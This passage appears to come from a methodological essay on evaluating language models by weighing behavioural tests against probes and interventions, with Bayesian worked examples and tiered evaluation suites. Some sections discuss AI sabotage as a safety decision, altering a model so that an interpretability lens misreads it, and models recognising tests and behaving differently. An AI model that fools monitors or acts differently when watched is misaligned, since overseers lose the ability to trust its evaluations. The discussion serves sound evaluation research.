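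Rushing thinks that giving behaviour only a little weight leads either to the same absurdity or to the view that sophisticated behaviour is very common. That view is quite plausible for language models, since many can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure.

### A Bayesian framework

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a way to make the dispute more precise. The tester gives each strategy that the model might be using a prior probability, then updates it according to how well the strategy predicts the result:

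P(strategy | result) ∝ P(strategy) × P(result | strategy)

The last term is the likelihood. It depends on what the task demands, because many strategies can pass an easy test. It also depends on auxiliary factors, which affect performance but are not part of the ability. For people, these include attention, motivation and the limits of working memory. For language models, they include the format of the prompt, the way the model cuts text into tokens, and the training data. The tester averages over them:

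P(result | strategy) = Σ P(result | strategy, factor) × P(factor)

For example, a model that tracks Maxi's belief might always pass a test in a format that suits it, but pass only half the time in other formats. If the tester is 80% confident that the format suits the model, the probability of a pass is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The talk concludes that the relative weight of the two kinds of evidence depends on what we already know about the system. Decades of research on people have narrowed down the strategies they plausibly use and measured the auxiliary factors, so behavioural tests can do much to separate the remaining hypotheses. For language models, researchers have only weak priors and understand the auxiliary factors poorly, so the same behaviour often fits several strategies. Internal evidence should therefore count for relatively more in models than in people, which supports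 Grzankowski's point about background knowledge.

This conclusion applies to hypotheses about how a model performs a task. If the question is how the model will behave in use, observing it under similar conditions is more direct evidence than a representation found in a laboratory. Internal tests also depend on auxiliary factors, such as the choice of layer, the strength of an edit and the data used to train a probe. These factors can mislead badly, as they did when the deception probes flagged a model for reciting an actor's line. The tester still has to estimate the likelihoods for each test.

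### A worked update

In this example with invented figures, the hypothesis that a model tracks what Maxi believes starts at a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The model passes the behavioural test with probability 0.9 if it tracks beliefs and 0.6 if it doesn't. A controlled intervention gives the predicted result with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false.

Each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

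likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false)

A behavioural pass has a ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a successful intervention has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the tests are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, the ratios multiply:

| Behavioural test | Intervention | Combined ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | success | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 86% |
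| pass | failure | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 | 27% |
| failure | success | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |
| failure | failure | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 6% |

A successful intervention supports the hypothesis more than a behavioural pass does, but failing either test counts equally against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.25. An easy test can therefore be useful for ruling out an ability even if passing it does little to confirm the ability. The prior also matters, since a tester who started at 10% would reach only 40% after two successes.

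Suppose the tester is less sure the prompt format suits the model, so the 0.9 falls to 0.7. A pass then has a ratio of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, and a failure has a ratio of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Neither result should change the tester's view much. Poorly understood auxiliary factors, such as prompt format, weaken behavioural evidence in this way.

A better behavioural test can be stronger evidence than the intervention. Friedman and Duede call for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. If the controlled Maxi stories lowered the chance of passing without tracking beliefs to 0.1, and a model that tracks beliefs still passed with probability 0.85, the ratio would be 8.5, more than twice that of the intervention. An uncontrolled probe might succeed with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false, for a ratio of about 1.2.

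Friedman and Duede later describe a severe test as one where failure almost certainly shows that the ability is absent, at least in that context. This differs from requiring that a test be hard to pass without the ability, because such a test can also be easy to fail with it, for instance when the instructions are confusing. A tester should therefore estimate both the probability of passing without the ability and the probability of failing with it.

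### Tests that share a weakness

Multiplying the ratios is wrong if the tests can go wrong for the same reason. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* warns about this in medicine and uses the chain rule of probability instead. For two successes, the combined ratio is

ratio for A × P(B succeeds | A succeeded, hypothesis true) / P(B succeeds | A succeeded, hypothesis false)

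Suppose that the behavioural test and the intervention both use two-cupboard stories, so a model that tracks only the last place Maxi saw the chocolate will do well on both. If the hypothesis is false, the possibilities might look like this:

| What the model does instead | Share | Passes behavioural test | Intervention succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the last place Maxi saw the chocolate | 20% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
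| Something else | 80% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Overall | 100% | 60% | 20% | 18% |

Each test's individual success rates are the same as before, but when the hypothesis is false, both succeed 18% of the time, rather than the 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% expected if they were independent. If the hypothesis is true and the tests are then independent, both succeed 72% of the time. The combined ratio is 0.72/0.18 = 4, no higher than for the intervention alone, so the probability rises to 80% rather than 86%.

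Repeating the intervention on more two-cupboard stories would hardly help, because the last-seen explanation predicts the same successes. The probability could never rise above 82%, whereas two more successes would raise it to 99% if each repetition counted as independent. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* makes the general point that repeating a medical test leads towards certainty only while the results remain independent given the patient's condition.

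The most useful next test in this example is behavioural. In the stories with the misleading phone call, a model that tracks beliefs might pass with probability 0.9, a last-seen model with probability 0.05 and the others with probability 0.5. A single pass would raise the probability that the model tracks beliefs from 80% to 97%.

Sharing a probe causes a similar problem. If the probe has found the last-seen direction, it will score well on two-cupboard stories, and steering along that direction may succeed for the same reason. A poorly chosen direction can also make both steering and ablation fail, and these should count as little more than one failure. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this pattern in medical testing, where a second test that is positively dependent on the first becomes better at detecting cases the first caught and worse at detecting those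 it missed.

Testers can reduce the dependence between the two tests by using new stories and by finding the direction again from separate data. They can also measure it by running both tests on small networks trained to have or lack the property. The tests share a weakness if, on networks that lack the property, both give false positives together more often than the product of their separate false-positive rates predicts.

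### Decodable information and wrong answers

Sometimes a probe finds the right answer in the activations while the model gives the wrong one. It is tempting to say that the model knows the answer but does not say it. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should check several other explanations, starting with the cheapest:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The format or the scoring hides a correct answer | Ask in several formats, and read a sample of the responses |
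| The probe relies on a cue that says little about the answer | Compare it with a simple baseline, and test it on a new source of data |
| The model does not use the information, or something else outweighs it | Intervene in the middle layers, and count new errors as well as corrections |

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, describe what looks like a clear case of internal evidence disagreeing with behavioural evidence. They put 80 questions to open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each question the evidence contradicts common sense, such as one about a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained on ordinary questions recovered the answer that fits the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

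Qwen2.5 7B scored 26% on these items when asked an ordinary yes-or-no question, but 99% when it chose between two arrows, each showing which thing causes the other. This behavioural result is the best evidence that the model could use the information and that the yes-or-no format hindered it. It also fits van Duijn and colleagues' hypothesis that structured prompts work by connecting existing representations to behaviour.

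The interventions are harder to interpret. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had got wrong and replaced the activation at layer 27 with one from a matching commonsense question. This corrected 57% of the answers, far more than a random activation did. But the model has only 28 layers, so the patch may have copied a finished "yes" or "no" rather than information about causes. Changing only the component along the direction they had identified had no reliable effect on the answers.

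Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the question format partly revealed the label in their main probe experiment, so they rely on a stricter set of items to support the probe. Qwen2.5 14B's ordinary answers were correct on those items too. The stricter controls therefore support the claim that the information is decodable, but they do not reproduce the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers.

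Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied a gap with more serious consequences. Given 400 medical messages, Qwen2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the 144 that described a hazard, or 45%. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. They describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold, whereas the 45% depends on how readily the model flags a hazard and on the keywords used to score its replies.

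The dataset may also have inflated the probe's score. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that recognised only the source of a message would have an AUC of about 0.83. The study's probe did much better than that, but it may have relied partly on the source of the messages.

The best steering method corrected 19 of the model's 79 misses but spoiled 4 of its 65 correct detections. In another model, activating or suppressing hazard-related concepts corrected at most 20% of misses and spoiled 53% of correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 31% of misses. If Basu and colleagues had counted only the corrections and left out the random control, the second method would have looked moderately successful.

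Even a very faint signal can be called "decodable". In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained small recurrent-depth models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly before they answer. The models had to follow chains of relations between entities in an artificial world, with 40 possible answers. On questions that the models had not yet answered correctly, probes identified the right answer 5.6% of the time in one model and 10.2% in another, compared with 4.8% and 4.6% for a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer. Both signals were statistically significant, but they were far below the 97% in Ding and Zhang's experiment, and saying that these models knew the answers would be misleading.

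Lam-Muir planned to follow the signal through training but found that the comparison would be invalid. A question left the sample once the model answered it correctly, so the probe's score could change only because the remaining questions were different. The same problem arises when testers compare probes on the questions each model gets wrong. Testers should choose a fixed set of questions before looking at the answers, and report the probe's accuracy on all of them.

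### Right answers and no representation

The opposite conflict arises when a model passes a severe behavioural test but the tester cannot find the representation. The tester may have looked for the wrong format, like the researchers who looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT instead of "mine" and "yours". The tester may also have looked in the wrong layer. Ding and Zhang trained a probe on one set of causal questions and tested it on another. It was right 84% to 91% of the time at layer 24, but only 51% to 61% at layer 16.

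The method of reading the activations can also fail. Basu and colleagues applied the model's unembedding step to each layer and looked for words such as "emergency". These words ranked around 13,000th on average in the last layer even when the model had correctly detected a hazard, although linear probes worked well at every layer. A probe may fail on unfamiliar items. In one of Ding and Zhang's controls, the model answered every question correctly, while a probe that had not been trained on similar items was right only 8% of the time.

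Or the model may work out Maxi's belief only when it reaches the question, in which case a search at the end of the story would find nothing. An agent might also keep the information outside its activations. Van Duijn and colleagues note that agents can store the state of the world in an external map and update it as they go. The tester should therefore read the agent's notes and files before searching its layers. Editing those notes and watching what the agent does next is also an intervention, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

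Patching whole activations is a useful next step because the tester does not have to guess the format of the representation. If every probe failed at a location but patching it between two Maxi stories switches the answer, the tester knows to look there for a better description of the representation.

A failed search is stronger evidence against the hypothesis when the search rarely misses real representations. If it misses them half the time, and correctly finds nothing 95% of the time when the representation is absent, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.95 and the probability of the hypothesis falls only from 50% to 34%. The tester can estimate the miss rate by running the same search for something the model clearly represents, such as where the chocolate is now. If the miss rate were 10% instead, the same failed search would lower the probability to about 10%.

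## Building a tiered evaluation suite

Behavioural and internal evidence are easier to combine when one suite runs every test on the same items, with pass conditions fixed before anyone sees a result. Each tier addresses one of the five questions, from whether the model behaves as if it had the representation to what mechanism is behind it. No existing suite covers all five, so an evaluator usually has to build some of the tiers.

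### One claim and several sets of data

Each claim has its own rival explanations to rule out and needs its own controls, so it is better to start with one narrow claim than with ten broad ones. It also helps to choose a property whose true value the tester controls, such as what the character Maxi believes in a false-belief story, which the plot determines. Whether a model intended to deceive is harder to test because nobody can look up the answer.

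All the tiers should use the same test items. The tester can see, for each story, whether the model answered correctly, whether the probe read the right belief and whether an edit changed the answer. If each tier has its own items, two tiers may disagree only because one set was harder.

The items used to fit a probe or choose a layer have to be different from those used in the final test. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect changes to their own activations. It used separate sets to choose the layer and strength of the change, to find the attention heads involved, to decide how many heads to include, and to run the final test. For each model, the study also kept only the 300 concepts on which that model did best in the first set. This is a reasonable way to study a mechanism, but the final accuracy describes favourable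 concepts, not concepts in general, and a report should say so next to the number.

### Null models and known positives

Each tier needs a null model for comparison, and random guessing is often too weak. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, asked models multiple-choice questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages. All the models beat chance, but none beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer. GPT-4o did best, with 36.7% correct. The internal tiers use the null models described earlier, such as untrained networks and random edits of the same size.

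A tier also needs a known positive, a system that has the property, to check that the test can be passed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The models' reports separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Ferrara also fine-tuned a model to report such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the test could detect the ability.

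A pass condition should specify the measure, the threshold, the null model and how to handle uncertainty. For example, it might require the whole 95% confidence interval for accuracy to lie above 80%. With 200 stories, the model would then have to answer at least 172 (86%) correctly.

### What to run first, and when to stop

Behavioural tests need one run per question. Probes need one run per story and a small classifier, while interventions need a new run for every edit. Exact patching of single connections takes a number of runs that grows with the number of connections. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), could use it only on its smallest models because of the compute required. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, so it needs only a small number of runs however many connections there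 are. A tester can use these estimates to choose the strongest candidates and then patch those exactly. Controls can take more compute than the test itself. For example, trying 100 random directions on 200 pairs of stories takes 20,000 edited runs.

Failing one tier should stop testing at the next only if the next tier's claim depends on passing the first. GPT-2 small got none of MIB's addition questions right, so it has no successful method of addition to find. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a model can do a task before analysing how it does so, and their tests of individual variables leave out examples the model gets wrong.

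In Ferrara's experiment, however, stopping after the behavioural tier would have hidden the most interesting result. The models did not reliably report whether their activations had been altered, but they still carried information about the alteration. Linear probes distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but expressed less confidence when its activations had been altered (an AUC of 0.647).

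| Tier that failed | Claims to drop | Work that can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How the model succeeds at the task | Looking for information that the model does not express |
| Information | That this probe can read the property | Patching whole activations |
| Use | That later layers rely on this direction | Building a monitor that only reads the direction |
| Label | That the direction means what its name suggests | Studying the mechanism under a corrected name |

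### An illustrative suite for belief tracking

All the figures in this example are invented. The claim is:

> When the model reads a short English story with two possible hiding places, it represents where a character believes an object is. The representation is a direction in the residual stream at the end of the sentence that determines what the character believes, and later layers use it to answer questions about that belief.

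The test set has 1,000 stories, 200 of each of five types. "First" means the place where the chocolate starts, and "second" means the other place. The chocolate starts in the blue cupboard in half the stories of each type and in the green one in the other half.

| Story | Maxi believes | Model answers correctly | Direction shows his belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi is away while someone moves the chocolate | first | 97% | 98% |
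| Maxi watches the move | second | 98% | 97% |
| Nobody moves it, but his sister phones and wrongly tells him that it is in the second place | second | 92% | 90% |
| Nobody moves it, and his sister tells a neighbour the same thing while Maxi is out of earshot | first | 88% | 58% |
| Maxi is away during the move, and his sister phones to tell him about it | second | 96% | 93% |

A model that always named the last place Maxi saw the chocolate would be right in 60% of these stories. A model that answered as if every phone call informed Maxi, whoever picked up, would be right in 80% but would fail every story about the neighbour. The suite therefore requires a model to pass each type of story, not just reach a passing average.

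The tester fits the probe on 2,000 other stories and chooses the layer on another 400. Both sets contain only the first two types of story, so the phone-call stories test the direction on cases it was not fitted to. Human writers who have not seen the templates write a further 300 stories. No two sets share names, objects or sentence templates. Except for the null models, the confidence interval must lie entirely on the passing side of each threshold.

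| Tier | Items | Pass condition | Null model | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | All 1,000 test stories | 80% correct in every type | Believing any call | 94% overall, 88% in the worst type: **pass** |
| Information | 400 test stories without calls, and 300 by human writers | 0.5 bits on the first set, 75% accuracy on the second | 20 untrained networks; a probe on word counts | 0.8 bits and 83%; best null model 0.1 bits: **pass** |
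| Use | 200 pairs made from the same 400 stories | An edit switches the answer about belief in 60% of pairs, and the answer about the real location in at most 10% | 100 random directions of the same size | 74% and 2%; random directions switch the belief answer in 3%: **pass** |
| Label | 600 test stories with calls | The direction shows Maxi's belief in 80% of every type | Last place seen; any call | 90%, 58% and 93%: **fail** |
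| Mechanism | 200 pairs of stories with calls | Swapping who heard the call changes the answer as the proposed algorithm predicts in 80% of pairs | Untrained networks; random circuits of the same size | **not run** |

The direction follows calls that Maxi receives, so it does not represent the last place he saw the chocolate. But in 42% of the neighbour stories it also follows a call he never heard. The model answers most of those stories correctly, so it must get the information about who heard the call from somewhere else. The tester can still claim that in stories without calls, Maxi's believed location is decodable and the model uses information along this direction. The direction was right 87% of the time on average across all five types, so a tester who checked only the average would have accepted the label.

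The tester should find where the model tracks who heard the call before searching for a mechanism. This means fitting a new probe with neighbour stories included and writing new test stories, because the old ones have influenced the design.

### Suites that read information

Holmes (Waldis and colleagues, 2024) tests what a model's activations contain about language. FlashHolmes, a shorter version, has nearly 200 probing datasets for 66 tasks, according to *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026). The tasks range from subject–verb agreement to working out which words refer to the same person, and most concern syntax or meaning. Holmes covers only the information tier, while the grammar questions of Arčon and colleagues cover only behaviour. Because the two suites share no items, comparing their results cannot establish whether a model fails to say something that its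 activations contain.

RepBench, from Li and colleagues, is broader. They collected the stated aims of 13,427 benchmark papers, grouped them into 182 categories, and found usable text for 94 of those categories. RepBench tests transfer to unseen benchmarks using 337 public datasets with 44,387 texts. Matching datasets to properties is a weak point in any such collection. The team reviewed 64 of the 378 initial matches and removed 25.

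Using more benchmarks improved matching. When the researchers limited their test to 16 properties with many benchmarks, they found the right partner 20.6% of the time with one benchmark on each side and 33.9% with three, compared with 6.25% by chance. RepBench also reaches the use tier in two cases. Directions found from its data produced the intended change in refusal on 82% to 91% of prompts, and in a second steering experiment they kept 78% of the effect achieved with the original, purpose-built data. But results for two behaviours provide little evidence about the other properties, and the published comparison of probes uses each method's best layer, which inflates all the scores.

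### Suites that test use and mechanism

MIB covers the later tiers. It has four tasks: sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions. For each task, it specifies which inputs to patch from and has a private test set. The private set for the name sentences uses new names and objects.

One track compares methods of finding circuits. If *m* measures performance, the faithfulness of a circuit is

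*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component is ablated. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and its score is the average distance between *f* and 1. Zero is perfect. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best method overall, a refined form of attribution patching, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. Because the score covers many sizes, nobody can improve it by picking a convenient size for one circuit.

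The second track tests how well methods can locate one variable of a proposed algorithm inside a model. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one and 30 + 47 does not. If the tester copies the "carry" variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best method produced the expected answer in 65% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 2 2B, so carrying is at best part of how these models add. An algorithm for multiple-choice questions, which first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter, did much better. MIB includes inputs on which "position" and "letter" predict different answers, and copying the position variable still gave the answer it predicted in 84% to 88% of cases at the best layers. Existing suites rarely test a label against a rival in this way. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw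 entries of the activations.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB improved on both tracks. Combining several methods helped them find circuits, and non-linear methods helped them locate variables. The new names in the private test set offer some protection against overly flexible maps, but an untrained network would be a more direct control.

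### Networks whose circuits are known

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to solve the name task with a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. They followed the approach of InterpBench, an earlier collection of such networks.

| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B (distance, lower is better) |
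|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | too expensive |
| Refined attribution patching | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Exact patching did worse than random on the known circuit, although it was nearly perfect on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain the poor result. Information flow routes, which look for components with similar outputs and inputs, tied with attribution patching on the known circuit but did worse than random on Llama. A known circuit is a valuable check on a method, but the trained-in circuit may be tidier than anything that develops in a real model, and doing well on it doesn't guarantee that a method will do well on real models.

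### Reading concepts that the model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) builds six sets of prompts to test the Jacobian lens. In each prompt, the model has to work out an intermediate concept without writing it down. Depending on the set, this concept is a missing link in a two-step question, a partial result in arithmetic, an idea shared between languages, a planned rhyme, the correct form of a misspelt word, or an unstated theme such as an emotion. For every word in the vocabulary, the Jacobian lens finds the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most increases the model's tendency to say that word now or later.

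The suite tests both whether information about a concept is present in the model and whether the model uses it. The Jacobian lens ranked the hidden concept higher than two older methods did on all six sets. Removing its direction for the concept also changed the output about twice as much as removing theirs on two-step questions, and swapping one concept for another more often produced the answer that the new concept implied. These intervention tests are partly circular because the method chooses directions by their effect on output, so some success is expected. It is harder for this circularity to explain why swapping an intermediate step produces the particular new answers predicted.

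The Jacobian lens came last on another measure, how well each method predicts the model's next word. The tuned lens, an older method, came first because it is trained to make that prediction, but it often skipped the intermediate concept. Averaging the two measures would have hidden that they favour opposite things. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes the Jacobian lens as useful for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but limited in practice.

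| Suite | Tiers covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes | Information | Whether models use what the probes find |
| RepBench | Information, and use for two behaviours | Behaviour on the same items |
| MIB | Use and mechanism, with a check on behaviour and some rival labels | Models larger than 8 billion parameters |
| Gurnee and colleagues' tasks | Information and use | Mechanism, and concepts longer than one token |
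| Ferrara's introspection tests | Behaviour and information, for changes the tester makes | Representations that arise in ordinary use |

### Four criteria for introspection

Some claims need several kinds of evidence by definition. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed four criteria for saying that a model introspects, meaning that it reports on its own internal state. In the original experiments, Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The models sometimes reported one, and production models never did in 100 runs without the added direction.

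Zou and colleagues applied the criteria to three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their prompt has ten labelled words. They added a concept direction at one of these words or at none, and the model had to name the altered position or answer "none".

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is correct | The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, against 10% by chance |
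| Grounding | The report depends on the state it describes | Redirecting one or two attention heads to another position usually changed the reported position to match |
| Internality | The state affects the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written | The text was identical in every run, and only the first token of the answer counted |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just translate the state into words | Separate heads influence whether the model reports a change and which position it names |

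Random directions of the same size did not help the models find the position, so the models were not just reacting to the size of the change. The mechanism for the last row involves 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers. When Zou and colleagues reset these heads to their normal values, the models stopped reporting a change, even if later heads still supplied its location. Macar and colleagues had earlier used a substitute network and also found a two-stage process.

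The evidence for the first three criteria is good within this task. The fourth is much less certain, because a simple detector of unusual activations could also have one part that determines whether to report a change and another that gives its location. False alarms are also a problem. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 63% of unaltered runs on average, but in only 13% when the positions were labelled with shuffled digits.

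In models of similar size, Ferrara found no ability to report changes. The two studies made different changes and asked different questions, and Zou and colleagues also tuned the strength of their changes and selected concepts for accuracy. The evidence doesn't support a general claim about whether small open models can introspect, so a defensible claim would name the change, the question and the model.

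### Triangulating evidence about consciousness

Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, propose a suite for assessing machine consciousness, which nobody can verify directly. Their Triangulated Consciousness Assessment Stack (TCAS) combines four kinds of evidence: behaviour, internal mechanisms, responses to disturbances, and a check on how much style sways human raters. It is meant to produce a range of probabilities for each theory of consciousness, but its rules forbid reporting any probability if the check on human raters is missing.

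In a trial on GPT-5.2 Pro, they could run only the behavioural and disturbance streams. The behavioural stream had three questions in five wordings each, and scored each question as

score = mean − 0.7 × √variance

so that answers which vary with the wording lose marks. The model scored 0.80 out of 1. It also passed a control in which a request to role-play a conscious being was not allowed to change the score by more than 0.05. It then failed all four disturbance tests, such as keeping its self-description stable when the prompt encouraged it to claim more or less. In line with their rule, Hughes and Nguyen reported no probability.

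Fixing the conditions in advance and refusing to fill in missing evidence are good practices for any suite. The behavioural score is hard to interpret. Answers score higher if they are specific, coherent and acknowledge uncertainty, so a model could get full marks for an answer with these qualities that denies it is conscious. GPT-5.2 Pro also judged its own answers. The disturbances changed the prompt or the sampling settings, never the activations, so even with a perfect result, both the score and the disturbance tests would have provided only behavioural evidence.

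Even a complete set of streams would not settle the matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) combines indicators at five levels, from behaviour to the relation between an organism and its environment. Its illustrative estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They vary with how one reads the evidence and which level one thinks consciousness depends on. Under TCAS's action table, that range would call for anything from standard deployment to a full welfare protocol. Because the assumptions change the answer this much, a suite should report results separately for each set of assumptions.

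### How suites go wrong

Averaging only the completed tiers gives a model with two good results and three missing tiers the same score as one that did equally well on all five. Averages within a tier can mislead too. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) ran Gurnee and colleagues' six tasks on open models and recorded how high the lens ranked the hidden concept. For Qwen2.5 7B, five of the six median ranks were between 1.5 and 65.5, but the median for unstated themes was 2,658, which raised the average to 462 and made the lens look as if it had failed overall. A suite should report each tier in its own row, mark missing tiers as "not run", and base the verdict on the weakest required tier.

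If every tier uses the same probe, any error in that probe affects them all, so at least the use and label tiers need a new direction, preferably found with a different method. In RepBench, logistic regression and the difference between average activations did about equally well overall, but logistic regression was best in 46% of the individual comparisons and the difference method in 26%. A result that holds with only one of them depends on the method as well as the model.

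Model size alone is not enough to extrapolate from small open models to frontier ones. On unstated themes, Llama 3.2 3B had a median rank of 114.5, far better than the larger Qwen2.5 7B. In Anthropic's models, Gurnee and colleagues found that the ability to hold a concept in mind on request tended to grow with size, so a small model may lack something that a large one has. If the behavioural results come from a frontier model and the probes from a small one, the table needs a column for the model, and the frontier model's internal tiers remain marked "not run".

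Finally, people may optimise against a suite, even unintentionally. A developer who keeps choosing the training run with the best probe scores will gradually select for models that suit the probe. Mackey and colleagues altered Llama 3.2 3B so that, for one sentence about fruit flies and bananas, the Jacobian lens ranked "toaster" first and "banana" 83rd, while the model's most likely continuation stayed the same. They tested only that sentence, but the result shows that unchanged behaviour does not prove a reading is still valid. Private test items, as in MIB, offer some protection. Keeping one whole method of reading the activations out of development is safer, provided it is used only for the final evaluation and replaced once its results have influenced training.

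## Choosing the grade of evidence a safety decision needs

A suite may return three passes, one failure and a tier marked "not run", and someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on the decision and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

A decision-maker can raise a false alarm, by acting on a problem that does not exist, or miss a real one. Let *F* be the cost of acting when the model is fine, *M* the cost of failing to act when the problem is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*, so acting is better when

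*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model would sabotage its work, and a miss would cost 20 units. With these invented figures, and assuming for simplicity that each action would prevent the same harm, the evidence needed varies widely:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of the model's logs | 0.1 | 0.5% | none |
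| Take away some of its tools | 1 | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| Cancel the release | 20 | 50% | 49 |

The developer should read the logs without waiting for more evidence. The intervention in the earlier worked update had a likelihood ratio of 4, which would justify taking away tools. Combined with the severe behavioural test, which had a ratio of 8.5, the ratio would be 34, which would still not justify cancelling the release.

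Clearing a model requires different evidence from raising an alarm about it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being a saboteur, and a test catches 95% of saboteurs but wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. An alarm raises the probability of sabotage to 28%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.11%. If the developer wants the risk below 0.1% before releasing the model without safeguards, a clean result isn't quite enough. Clearance depends most on how often the test misses a real problem, which evaluators seldom know for rare behaviours.

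### Matching the evidence to the decision

Gupta and colleagues match their three levels to decisions. Behavioural evidence can be enough to start monitoring, investigate further or disclose a failure in a model's documentation. Evidence of harmful effects strengthens the case for restricting deployment or outside regulation. They reserve causal evidence mainly for high-reliability safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will remain safe even when conditions change. They call these matches indicative, because the threshold also depends on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be.

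The table below adds two decisions that their mapping leaves out, and applies the five questions to each.

| Decision | Gupta and colleagues' level | What the evaluator needs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor or disclose a behaviour | behavioural | The model behaves this way in the stated setting |
| Restrict the model | functional | The behaviour also does harm in realistic use |
| Use a probe as an alarm | not covered | The information is decodable and the label fits, on the kind of text the probe will monitor |
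| Remove a behaviour by editing the model | not covered | The model uses the representation, and no backup pathway produces the same behaviour |
| Argue that the model will stay safe in new conditions | causal-mechanistic | The cause of the good behaviour will still operate in those conditions |

The levels are only a rough guide. If the possible harm is severe enough, a behavioural test with few false alarms might justify a restriction before anyone has studied the effects on users.

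### Acting before the evidence is complete

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for evidence can delay necessary action. Opponents of regulation used such demands to delay action on tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that this worry applies especially to deception and similar failures, which are unprecedented and hard to measure. Researchers who insist on clean measurements may neglect these risks.

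They reply that someone may reasonably act on uncertain evidence but should not describe it as settled. Behavioural evidence can already justify documentation, outside evaluation and incident reporting, because these don't depend on settled science. Overclaiming draws limited resources away from real vulnerabilities and makes later warnings less credible.

This answers the objection for scientific language, but less well for restrictions, because a study of how a behaviour affects people may take months and the model may be in use throughout. The cost calculation allows a temporary restriction in the meantime. The objection is also stronger when the developer controls access to the model, since the evidence may be weak only because nobody outside the company could collect more. Measures that produce evidence, such as outside evaluation, should therefore require the least evidence to start.

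### Why a recognised test is weak evidence

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

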